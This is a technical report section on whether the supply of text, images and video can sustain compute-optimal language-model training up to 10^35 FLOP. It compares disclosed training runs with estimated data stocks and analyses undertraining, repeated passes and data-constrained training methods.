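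### What disclosed training runs used

In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 criteria for how much developers disclose about pretraining. Thirty-seven gave the size of the training data, but only three adequately broke it down by subject and only two by language. Readers can therefore usually find out how many tokens a model processed, but not how many of those tokens were unique or how many were written by people.

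Developers have published enough detail about four models to compare the amount of text used to train them with the compute-optimal amount. The Beam and DeepSeek-V4 reports cover three of them, and *Kimi K2* (2025) covers the fourth, which is also from China. All four are mixture-of-experts models, so the table counts only the parameters active for each token. The last two columns are this report's own calculations from C = 6ND and the ratio of 20.

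| Model | Tokens processed | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Compute-optimal tokens for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 | 5.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,500 | 2.9 trillion |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 23.4 billion | 1,000 | 3.3 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 480 | 3.2 trillion |

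These developers used 5 to 11 times as much text as the rule of 20 recommends. Even if the best ratio for such models is 60, they used 3 to 6 times as much as they needed. A developer short of text would choose a larger model and less text, so the total quantity of text evidently did not limit these runs. However, the runs used 10^25 FLOP or less, which is small by the standards of 2026. A developer with a hundred times more compute could not keep the same ratios, because it would need ten times as much text.

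Some kinds of text are already scarce. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique, so the model trained on the average token 1.7 times. It trained on code 2.3 times and on scientific and mathematical text 2.1 times, but on English web pages only 1.5 times. Reflection says it repeated some datasets both to reach the planned length of the run and to give the model more practice on valuable material.

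For Korean, the shortage affects the whole language. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built mainly for Korean users and trained on about 19.7 trillion tokens. Its developer, Upstage, says its basic problem is the lack of good Korean text, and it had AI models write 4.5 trillion of the tokens. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the next version, which the company built from parts of the first model and trained on about 12 trillion more tokens. One trillion of these came from a second pass over the best of the text it had just used.

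Developers also share a good deal of their data, so the datasets of different companies cannot be added together to estimate how much text exists. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training run of about 12.5 trillion tokens, some 70% of which came from collections NVIDIA had released publicly. According to the report, other tokenizers would count the same text as more than 15 trillion tokens, because Motif's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, uses longer pieces than most. This difference alone can make comparisons between developers off by a fifth or more.

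Scanned documents are one of the few large sources of human writing that developers have begun to use more thoroughly. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), about another Korean model, describes a program that recovers text from PDF files, and Reflection built a similar system for Beam. A.X K2's 8.2 trillion tokens of training data include books, web pages and model-generated text. PDF text adds to the totals from web pages, but none of these developers reports enough of it to change the order of magnitude. Upstage recovered 0.4 trillion tokens this way for the first Solar Open, about 2% of its data.

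### Text that developers cannot collect

Most of what people write is not on public web pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text is on closed platforms, which require users to log in, by extrapolating from four large ones. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who write an average of one post and five comments a month, or roughly 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Facebook receives 3.6% of web traffic, so if other platforms have the same ratio of text to traffic, the total would be about 3,000 trillion tokens. Starting from Twitter, Instagram and Reddit instead, the same calculation gives totals of 1,370 trillion, 580 trillion and 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four totals is 760 trillion, which Villalobos and colleagues expect to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

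Private messages may contain more. In 2020 Meta's messaging apps, which include WhatsApp, carried about 100 billion messages a day. Messages in a WhatsApp sample averaged 5.66 words, which the researchers convert to 4.5 tokens, for a total of 165 trillion tokens a year. The token count should be higher than the word count, because a token is shorter than a word on average. At 0.8 words per token, the average message is 7.1 tokens long and the total is about 260 trillion tokens a year (own calculation). For email, the researchers assume that 10% of the roughly 100 trillion messages sent each year are unique and that these have 50 words each, which gives 625 trillion tokens.

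Villalobos and colleagues exclude text on closed platforms and in private messages from their main estimate. Training on private messages would violate the privacy of people who never agreed to it, and would probably be challenged in court. The text belongs to competing companies, so no single developer could use all of it, and much of it is likely to be less useful than web pages. Adding all of it to the upper estimate for the indexed web would give about 3,000 trillion raw tokens. Developers would then run out of text only a year and a half later, because demand more than doubles each year.

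Copyright affects a smaller amount of text, but much of it is unusually good. In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI judged that copyright was unlikely to reduce the total supply by much. Whether training a model counts as fair use, the exception in US copyright law, was still in dispute. Epoch AI expected enforcement to be limited because individual bloggers would struggle to prove that a model trained on their pages or to afford a lawsuit. Newspapers and other large publishers can do both, but they can also sell licences. By then OpenAI had made deals with Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *Time* and Vox Media.

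That argument concerns the number of tokens. Epoch AI acknowledged that restrictions would fall most heavily on books and respected news outlets, which are edited and mostly accurate. Licences restrict some code too, and Reflection removed such files before training Beam. If developers lose the better sources, the effective stock shrinks by more than the token count suggests.

Developers could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or about 90 trillion tokens. That is roughly as much as the usable text of the indexed web, but the wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, so they think paying people to write makes sense only for small amounts of specialised text.

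The web also contains a growing amount of AI-written text. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year (own calculation). Most of that text goes to individual users, but any of it they publish online adds web pages without adding human writing. Villalobos and colleagues exclude AI-written text from their estimate based on the number of internet users. Their estimate from Google's index does not exclude it, so a new count by that method would include any AI-written pages Google has indexed since the original count.

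### Whether images and video can stand in for text

Comparing images with text requires estimating how many text tokens an image is equivalent to. One study found that an image contains at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while programs that convert images for AI models often use hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues took the geometric mean, about 30. At that rate, ten years of the world's photographs come to a few hundred trillion tokens. That total includes photographs that never leave people's phones, so a developer could collect less.

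For video, they start with YouTube, where users upload about a trillion seconds a year. They count each second as one image and assume ten years of uploads at that rate. YouTube has 7% of internet traffic, so they divide by 0.07 to cover other sites. Their published total is 1,350 trillion tokens, but the inputs they list multiply to about 4,300 trillion (own calculation). Epoch AI's 2024 study used about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video for the whole internet, at 22 tokens each, for a combined total of about 400 trillion tokens. Its estimate for publicly available audio was 50 trillion to 100 trillion.

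All these totals assume that a model learns as much from 30 tokens of video as from 30 tokens of text, which nobody has shown. Each frame of a video is usually almost the same as the last. The useful part may be mostly speech, and Villalobos and colleagues note that people speak at no more than 4 or 5 tokens a second. If someone talked through every one of the internet's 10 trillion seconds of video, the transcripts would come to at most 50 trillion tokens (own calculation), and much of that video has no speech.

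There is some evidence that training on one kind of data helps a model learn from another. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found in 2023 that models learned better from some even mixtures of text and other data than from either alone. Epoch AI cites similar results for speech and text, but says there is too little research to conclude that images or video would improve a model's language ability. Developers have also included images for a separate reason: customers want models that can interpret them. In 2024, images made up 10% to 40% of the training data for models that handled both text and images.

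Cameras can produce far more data than writers can. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce 2 × 10^17 seconds of video, many thousands of times what is on the internet now. Astronomy and genomics add several million terabytes a year, on the order of 10^18 tokens. Either source would provide enough tokens to meet the requirement of 580 quadrillion. But almost all the camera footage would show nothing happening, scientific measurements are highly repetitive and noisy, and nobody knows whether a model that predicts telescope readings gets any better at writing a scientific paper.

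### How large a run the data would allow by 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study combined text, images, video and audio into a range for 2030. It estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens, enough for compute-optimal runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The study gives an example of how the total could reach the top of the range:

1. The indexed web has 2 quadrillion tokens of text, the high end of the estimate.
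2. The internet has 40 trillion images and seconds of video, worth 100 tokens each, which adds 4 quadrillion.
3. The total of 6 quadrillion doubles by 2030.
4. Filtering removes 80%, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
5. Models get the full benefit of ten passes, for about 20 quadrillion effective tokens.

Every number in the example is generous. The allowance for repetition is twice the maximum that Villalobos and colleagues accepted, and two thirds of the tokens are visual. With the study's central figure for images and video, the high figure for text, and the other steps unchanged, the total would be about 10 quadrillion tokens (own calculation), five sixths of them text.

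For text alone, the study compared the 15 trillion tokens in the largest known datasets with about 500 trillion on the indexed web, and concluded that developers could use 30 times more. But developers had already filtered the datasets, while the web figure was for unfiltered text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web has about 100 trillion tokens after filtering, so developers would have to repeat text to reach 500 trillion.

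Epoch AI did not expect data to be the tightest limit. It estimated that by 2030 electricity would allow runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP and chip production 10^29 to 5 × 10^30, and it gave 2 × 10^29 as the likely maximum. A compute-optimal run of that size would need about 820 trillion tokens (own calculation), more than twice the central estimate of the effective stock of text. Even for this run, which is about 500,000 times smaller than the Skeptic's 10^35 FLOP, developers would have to use images and video, use generated text, or train a larger model on less data than is compute-optimal.

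## The size of the gap under different assumptions

The data gap is the number of tokens a compute-optimal run needs divided by the number developers have. A run of 10^35 FLOP needs 580 quadrillion tokens, and the effective stock of text is about 300 trillion, so the gap is a factor of about 1,900, or 3.3 orders of magnitude.

The table repeats this calculation for other benchmarks and other supplies. Each cell gives the requirement divided by the supply, with orders of magnitude in brackets. All results are this report's own calculations.

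| Benchmark (FLOP) | Tokens needed | One training set, 15 trillion | Effective stock, 300 trillion | Whole web, 3,100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 120 (2.1) | 6 (0.8) | no gap |
| 10^32 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1,200 (3.1) | 61 (1.8) | 6 (0.8) |
| 3 × 10^32, recalculated | 2.3 × 10^16 | 1,600 (3.2) | 78 (1.9) | 8 (0.9) |
| 10^34 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 12,000 (4.1) | 610 (2.8) | 59 (1.8) |
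| 10^35 | 5.8 × 10^17 | 38,000 (4.6) | 1,900 (3.3) | 190 (2.3) |

The two bottom rows are the original forecasts. The 10^32 row is roughly Epoch AI's median when it treats the Direct Approach as an upper bound. Also using the corrected Chinchilla constants would lower that median to about 10^30.

Four of the rows assume 20 tokens per parameter. The recalculated row uses the corrected constants for both the FLOP figure and the token count, and its ratio is about 11. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the ratio changes with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). With the corrected constants the exponent is −0.025, which lowers the ratio from 20 at Chinchilla's scale to about 11 at 3 × 10^32 FLOP. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives some independent support for a ratio that low. It reports optimal ratios of 10 to 12 on two collections of web text, with no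 clear trend as compute grew.

The supply columns measure different things. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and *Motif 3* reports roughly the same number for 2026, so the 15-trillion column compares a future run with a past one, not with all the text that exists. That figure also goes out of date quickly. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the limits of scaling, reports that two 2025 models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Against 40 trillion, the gap at 10^35 FLOP falls to 4.2 orders of magnitude.

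The whole-web column is an upper limit because it includes closed platforms. Adjusting its raw count for quality and repeated passes, as Villalobos and colleagues do for the indexed web, lowers the count to about 2,400 trillion tokens and widens each gap in the column by only 0.1 orders of magnitude.

### Why five orders needs the supply of 2023

The Skeptic in *Will scaling work?* puts the data shortfall at 10^35 FLOP at five orders of magnitude, which is exact if the supply is about 6 trillion tokens. The shortfall is 4.8 orders with the 10 trillion tokens that researchers estimated in 2022 and 4.6 with Llama 3's 15 trillion, both of which round to five. With the effective stock, it is 3.3 orders.

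Raising the requirement while keeping the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens doesn't justify a gap of five orders of magnitude either. For the gap to be that large, a run would need 3 × 10^19 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that takes about 3 × 10^38 FLOP, some 3,000 times the Skeptic's benchmark. Alternatively, the exponent b, which sets how fast data grow with compute, would have to be about 0.63 (own calculations). The highest published value, 0.59, is also the least reliable.

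### The compute at which the gap closes

Solving the Chinchilla shortcut for compute instead of data gives the largest compute-optimal run that a given supply allows:

C = 6D²/20 = 0.3 D²

Developers can follow the Chinchilla rule without running out of text up to a break-even point of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP if the stock is 300 trillion tokens, or about 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP if it is 400 trillion. Epoch AI's summary pairs the lower stock with the higher compute figure, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the stock.

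The largest run of 2026 is 20 to 40 times smaller, based on the outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will close that gap in about two years.

Training compute scales with the square of the data, so a tenfold error in the estimated data stock becomes a hundredfold error in the break-even compute. The stock's 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens gives a break-even range of 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The bottom of that range is only about twice the compute of the largest training run of 2026.

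The break-even point also depends on the exponent. These estimates all use the stock of 300 trillion tokens and the same starting point of 100 billion tokens at 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The break-even is about 8 × 10^28 FLOP with DeepSeek's exponent of 0.47, 10^28 with Llama 3's 0.53 and 2 × 10^27 with Imbue's 0.59 (own calculations).

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that mixture-of-experts models will reach the data limit sooner. It takes the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta measured for Llama 3 and multiplies by six, the increase found for models that use one in 32 of their parameters at a time. At the resulting 240 tokens per active parameter, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens and a run of 5 × 10^28 would need 1,400 trillion. The largest run that 300 trillion tokens could supply falls to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

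There are two reasons to discount that figure. First, correcting for the bias that Czech and colleagues found in Meta's method lowers the ratio from 40 to about 16. Six times 16 is about 100, which puts the break-even near 6 × 10^27 FLOP (own calculation). Second, such models need less compute to reach the same loss, so they use up the text at a lower FLOP count but not at a lower level of ability.

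The gap may also open slowly once developers pass the break-even point. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that a training system costing about $140 billion will make a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP possible around 2028. It projects that spending will then stop growing, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success, and that compute will increase only as fast as chips get cheaper, by about 1.4-fold a year. Compute-optimal data would then grow by 18% a year, while Villalobos and colleagues expect the web to grow by 0% to 10%. The gap would widen by 0.03 to 0.07 orders of magnitude a year, and a physical run of 10^35 FLOP would be more than 40 years away (own calculations). On that path, a developer would be short of compute for the Skeptic's run long before its text fell short by a factor of 1,900.

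### Which inputs matter most

At a fixed benchmark of 10^35 FLOP, the inputs rank as follows by how far they move the gap:

1. The choice of supply moves it by two to three orders. Going from 15 trillion tokens to the whole web changes it by 2.3, and starting from the Skeptic's implied 6 trillion changes it by 2.7. Uncertainty about the effective stock alone accounts for one order.
2. The range of published exponents moves it by 1.6 orders. Against the effective stock, the gap is 2.9 with DeepSeek's exponent and 4.5 with Imbue's. The effect is smaller nearer the experiments, at about 1.0 order for a run of 10^30 FLOP.
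3. Ten times less compute moves it by half an order.
4. Replacing 20 tokens per parameter with 11 moves it by about 0.1.

The ranking understates the importance of the FLOP figure, because forecasters disagree about it by much more than a factor of ten. Raising the requirement from 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP widens the gap by 2.5 orders of magnitude, as much as it varies across the supply columns. Barnett's distribution for the requirement had a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude in FLOP, which corresponds to about 1.5 orders of magnitude of data in either direction.

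The fourth item also assumes that researchers know roughly what the ratio is. Videau and colleagues found that the difference between the ratio predicted by the Chinchilla law and the one predicted by their own law grows with scale, reaching a factor of 100 at the largest scales they considered. At fixed compute, that is a tenfold difference in tokens.

In the Direct Approach, the scaling law's constants affect both the FLOP benchmark and its conversion to tokens. The gap between the tokens required and the effective stock is 3.9 orders of magnitude with the original constants in both steps, and 1.9 with the corrected ones.

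*Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 study of the Direct Approach by Convergence Analysis, found a similar shift. Convergence Analysis reran a notebook published with the method, first with DeepMind's constants and then with the corrected ones, and the median compute requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. This hundredfold drop is close to the factor of 200 in the recalculated benchmark. Both figures are higher than the ones here, probably because the notebook uses somewhat different assumptions about text length and human judges.

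Convergence Analysis also lists the constants that result if the five outlying runs stay in the data. With those constants, the same steps give a benchmark of about 10^31 FLOP and 1.4 quadrillion tokens, and the gap against the effective stock shrinks to 0.7 orders of magnitude (own calculation). That result deserves little weight because the standard error on B, the constant in the data term, is about five times B itself, and the published exponents are rounded. Still, including or excluding five of the 245 recovered runs can change the gap by more than an order of magnitude.

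### Counting repeated passes twice

The effective stock already allows for a model training on the same text several times. Such repetition is often cited as a reason the gap is smaller, but it narrows the gap only when the supply is measured in distinct tokens.

The 300 trillion tokens already include the gain from training on the same text repeatedly. Multiplying them by another five for repetition counts that gain twice, giving 1,500 trillion and reducing the gap at 10^35 FLOP from 3.3 orders of magnitude to 2.6. The stock has only about 100 trillion distinct tokens, so repetition would have to be as useful as having 15 times as much text, which Villalobos and colleagues rejected as impractical. Discounting again for quality makes the gap too large, because the effective stock already excludes 60% to 90% of the web's text.

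Comparing tokens processed with a requirement for new text causes the same error. *Musings on Text Data Wall* considers 100 trillion tokens repeated 20 times, or 2 quadrillion tokens processed. The recalculated requirement is 12 times that number. But if repeating a text is worth at most as much as having five times as much new text, the 100 trillion tokens are equivalent to at most 500 trillion new ones, and the requirement is at least 47 times as large (own calculation).

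### Mixing effective FLOP with today's data

Epoch AI states the benchmark in effective FLOP with 2023 algorithms, so 580 quadrillion tokens is what a developer using 2023 methods would need. Developers in 2026 use newer methods. If part of the improvement since 2023 came from models learning more per token, dividing 580 quadrillion by the size of a 2026 dataset overstates the gap.

A 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2023 would leave a gap against the effective stock of 3.3 orders of magnitude if it all came from using less compute per token, 1.9 if it all came from learning more per token, and 2.6 if it came equally from both (own calculations). Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (95% interval 0.1 to 0.8), and say that nobody knows how much of this comes from using less data. A gap of 3.3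 orders would close in about eight years if all of it did and the rate held, but would not shrink if none of it did.

The opposite mistake is to estimate the data requirements of a run that has already happened from its effective FLOP instead of its physical FLOP. This makes developers look as if they have already run out of data. For the largest run of 2026, the Chinchilla shortcut gives 340 trillion tokens from effective FLOP (about 3.5 × 10^28), more than the whole effective stock, but only about 66 trillion from physical FLOP (own calculations).

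### The gap in plain quantities

People posted 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens of text online in 2024. At that rate, it would take 1,200 to 3,200 years to produce 580 quadrillion tokens, and 46 to 130 years to produce the recalculated requirement of 23 quadrillion (own calculations). Both estimates count everything people post, before any filtering.

Divided equally among 8 billion people, the larger requirement is about 72 million tokens each, or about 760 novels. The recalculated requirement is about 30 novels each, and the effective stock, including repeats, is less than half a novel each.

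The 10 million typists that Villalobos and colleagues imagine would take 6,600 years to write 580 quadrillion tokens. At $200 billion a year, the low end of what their wages would cost, the total would be $1.3 quadrillion, about eleven times the world's yearly output. Meeting the recalculated requirement would take them about 260 years and cost $53 trillion, a little under half of one year's world output (own calculations).

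The Skeptic's figure of 2 billion years of human input implies that a person takes in about 440 words a minute, day and night. At that rate, one person would need 1 million years to read the effective stock of training data and 80 million years to read the recalculated requirement.

Waiting for the web to grow would not help much. At 10% a year, the fastest growth Villalobos and colleagues allow for, the effective stock would take about 80 years to grow 1,900-fold and 46 years to grow 78-fold (own calculations).

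## Training with less data than the optimum

A developer who runs short of text can still use more compute to train on the text it has. Patel acknowledges in a footnote to *Will scaling work?* that this could make up for a slight data deficit but not one of five orders of magnitude. Under the Chinchilla law, making up for a threefold shortage takes little extra compute, a fivefold shortage takes about twelve times the compute, and no amount of compute is enough beyond a sevenfold shortage.

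Four practices are easy to confuse here:

- Undertraining uses a larger model and less text than the compute-optimal split.
- Repetition trains the model on the same text more than once.
- Data-efficient training changes the method so that a model learns more from each token.
- Overtraining uses a smaller model and more text than the compute-optimal split.

### The ceiling on undertraining

If the amount of text D is fixed, making the model larger reduces only the size penalty A/N^α in the Chinchilla law, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of E + B/D^β.

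To see how good that loss is, compare it with a compute-optimal run on more text. At the optimal split the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, so the reducible loss is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Let D₀ be the text the developer has and D* the text in the compute-optimal run. The two losses are equal when

B/D₀^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D*^β

and solving for the ratio of the two amounts of text gives

D*/D₀ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

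An infinitely large model is therefore as good as a compute-optimal run on that many times more text. A, B, E and D₀ all cancel, so the ceiling depends only on the two exponents and is the same at every scale. Compute in a compute-optimal run grows as D^(1+β/α), so the data ratio can be converted into a compute ratio. The results below are this report's own calculations.

| Constants | Equivalent increase in text | Equivalent increase in compute |
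|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 8.5 times | 51 times |
| Corrected fit | 7.1 times | 56 times |
| Corrected fit including the five outlying runs | 6.4 times | 72 times |

Epoch AI reached a similar result with a toy model based on the original law. With the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the gains from making the model larger levelled off at the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling (closer to 1.7). A compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, so a larger model trained on the same text could match a compute-optimal run of at most about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP (own calculation).

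The gains shrink as a developer adds compute without adding data. With the corrected constants, a developer who starts at the optimum and uses ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same data gets the equivalent of 6.4 times the compute used at the optimum. Using 100 times the compute gives the equivalent of 19 times, and using 1,000 times gives the equivalent of 34 times (own calculations).

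### What a shortage costs

Suppose that a compute-optimal run would need k times more text than the developer has. The data penalty is then k^β times larger than planned, and the model has to be big enough for its size penalty to fall by the same amount. Writing ρ for β/α, the compute needed to reach the planned loss is multiplied by

(1/k) × [ρ / (1 + ρ − k^β)]^(1/α)

The factor 1/k accounts for the smaller amount of text the run processes, and the rest is the increase in model size. The table uses the corrected constants and assumes 20 tokens per parameter at the optimum (own calculations).

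| Text short by a factor of | Model larger by | Compute multiplied by | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 3.2 | 7.5 | 2.35 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 17 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 62 | 12 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 450 | 75 | 0.007 |
| 7 | 240,000 | 35,000 | 0.00001 |
| More than 7.1 | no model is large enough | | |

Undertraining therefore reduces any data gap by at most 0.85 orders of magnitude. A gap of one order shrinks to a factor of 1.4, so the best possible result matches a compute-optimal run with half the intended compute. For a gap of two orders, the best result matches a run with about 1/225 of the intended compute, and for three orders, about 1/25,000 (own calculations). The Skeptic's gap shrinks from five orders to a little over four.

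Undertraining matters most for the lowest benchmark considered so far, 10^30 FLOP. A run of that size would optimally use about six times the effective stock of text. That ratio is under the ceiling, but to reach the same loss with the existing stock, the developer would have to use about 95 times as much compute, or about 10^32 FLOP (own calculation).

*Musings on Text Data Wall* takes a slightly more hopeful view, noting that in several published plots the curve of loss against model size seems to flatten as compute grows, so missing the optimum might matter less for large runs. The Chinchilla law partly supports this. The absolute penalty for a poor split of compute between model size and data shrinks along with the reducible loss, but undoing that penalty still takes the same proportion of extra compute.

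### Where the loss law is weakest

These calculations apply the law where it fits worst. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data, they dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. The table above falls below 0.4 tokens per parameter at about a fourfold shortage, so the rows below that point extrapolate beyond the data used in the fit. Including the five runs lowers the ceiling only from 7.1 to 6.4 times, but that check still assumes that the formula has the right shape.

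Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, lists three faults that give good reason to doubt the shape of the Chinchilla formula when data are scarce. The loss the formula predicts goes to infinity as the amount of training text approaches zero, although a model that has learned nothing does no worse than guessing. The formula has no term for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. It also treats a token read twice as two different tokens.

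The formula adds the two penalties, so having 100 million tokens instead of 400 million should harm a small model and a large one equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the harm grew with model size. Larger models gained less from their size when text was scarce, so the true ceiling on undertraining is probably lower than the formula implies.

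Without special precautions, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens with the usual settings and the best number of passes over the data for each model size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The additive law cannot produce that result, because under it a larger model always does slightly better.

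### How much repetition is worth

The effective stock already includes a two- to fivefold gain from repeating text, which comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, some for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of experiments they fixed the amount of distinct text and varied the model size and the number of epochs. In another they fixed the compute and reduced the amount of distinct text, repeating it to fill the run.

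Up to four passes cost almost nothing. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the fading value of later passes with a formula for effective data:

D′ = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Training on the same text four times is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. The fivefold gain that Villalobos and colleagues consider practical takes between five and six passes (own calculations).

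The paper acknowledges a fault in its formula. With enough passes over the same data, loss starts to rise again, but effective data in the formula never falls. The fit left out most of the runs that overfitted.

Chai and Xiong (2026) later measured the effect of repetition more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They compared each run on repeated text with a run on a single pass of the same text and a run of the same length on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes near 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300.

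They found that the extra loss depends on the number of extra passes multiplied by the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. This explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. If distinct text grows along with the model, the best number of passes on web text stays near four. If the text is fixed at a billion tokens, the best number falls from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. A developer that has already collected the whole web has a fixed supply of text, so its models can make fewer useful passes as they grow.

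Undertraining and repeating data work poorly together, because a larger model overfits the same text after fewer passes. Chai and Xiong estimate that with 500 million distinct tokens, a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes reaches the lowest loss. Beyond that point, a larger model or more passes would increase the loss, at least within the range they tested. That run takes about 40 times the compute of the best single-pass run on the same text. If the same multiple held for the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable web text, a developer with ordinary methods could make good use of only about 10^29 FLOP (own calculations).

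Developers get much better results from repeated text by going through the whole collection before starting again than by repeating each part several times in a row. Code is more predictable than prose and tolerates less repetition. In one experiment, the best number of passes over code was 2.5 to 3.1, slightly more than the 2.3 passes Reflection made over Beam's code.

It is unclear whether repeating data is as useful for the largest models. In Chai and Xiong's formula, a run with 20 tokens per parameter and four passes has a loss about 0.01 bits per byte higher than a run on fresh text, whatever its size. In the units of the Chinchilla law that is about 0.03 (own calculation, at four bytes per token). A compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens has only about 0.02 of reducible loss left, so by this formula repeated passes would do more harm than good at that scale. The real penalty probably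 shrinks as models grow. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a penalty of 0.5% on their largest model, which is roughly 0.01 in the same units, a third of what the formula gives, although the training methods differ. But that model is tiny by current standards, and the estimate of 300 trillion effective tokens depends on the penalty shrinking fast enough.

### Fixed data and free compute

A developer with 10^35 FLOP of compute would have far less text than the optimum for training. Several groups have simulated this situation by training on a small, fixed dataset without limiting compute.

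Kim and colleagues found that the usual settings were badly wrong for training with less data than the optimum. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, which discourages memorising. Developers normally set it to 0.1, but the largest models trained on 200 million tokens needed about 3.2. With that change, larger models always did better, and the loss fell toward a floor of 3.43, compared with a best of 3.75 under the usual settings.

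They reduced the lowest achievable loss further with ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. They estimated a loss of 3.17 if both the size and the number of models grow without limit. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. Both figures are extrapolations, but the largest ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the usual method trained on 3.75 times as much text. The usual method already uses the best model size and number of passes over the text, so these gains are in addition to those from repeating the text.

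Training that ensemble for about 16 passes takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 11,000 times as much as a single compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. If the same multiple applied to 100 trillion distinct tokens, training would take about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. That is about 25,000 times the largest run of 2026 but a small fraction of the Skeptic's 10^35 (own calculations).

An ensemble also takes more computation to run, since every member has to process every request. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation, which trains a new model on text generated by the existing ones. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on a mixture of the original text and text from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

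They also report a much larger gain, 17.5-fold, for an existing 3-billion-parameter model that they trained further on mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, got 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one copy trained on the full collection of 73 billion got 39.2%. However, part of the improvement came from updating the model after smaller batches of text, which alone raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The run on 73 billion tokens didn't use smaller batches and might have scored higher with them, so the 17.5 probably overstates how much text the method saves.

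Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, confirmed the effect of weight decay by adding a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the penalty is the number of extra passes multiplied by the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens and by a constant for how easily the model overfits. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut that constant by about 70%. It also made single-pass training worse at every budget, so strong weight decay helps only when a developer repeats text heavily.

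Lovelace and colleagues also reversed older advice from Muennighoff and colleagues to spend extra compute on more passes rather than a larger model. They traced that advice to the constants in the older fit, which came from DeepMind's runs and explained only 71% of the variation in the single-pass results. New constants fitted to those results explained 99%, and with them the older data supported larger models too. With 500 million distinct tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the optimum is 950 million parameters and seven passes under the older law, but 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under the new one. When they trained both, the larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

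Their law still implies, oddly, that extra compute can be harmful. On 100 million tokens, the best loss it predicts starts rising once the budget passes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, as Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. They attribute this to keeping weight decay and other settings the same at every scale. They based their own training setup on Slowrun, a contest to train a language model on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute, and tuned the settings for 110 combinations of dataset, model size and number of passes over the data.

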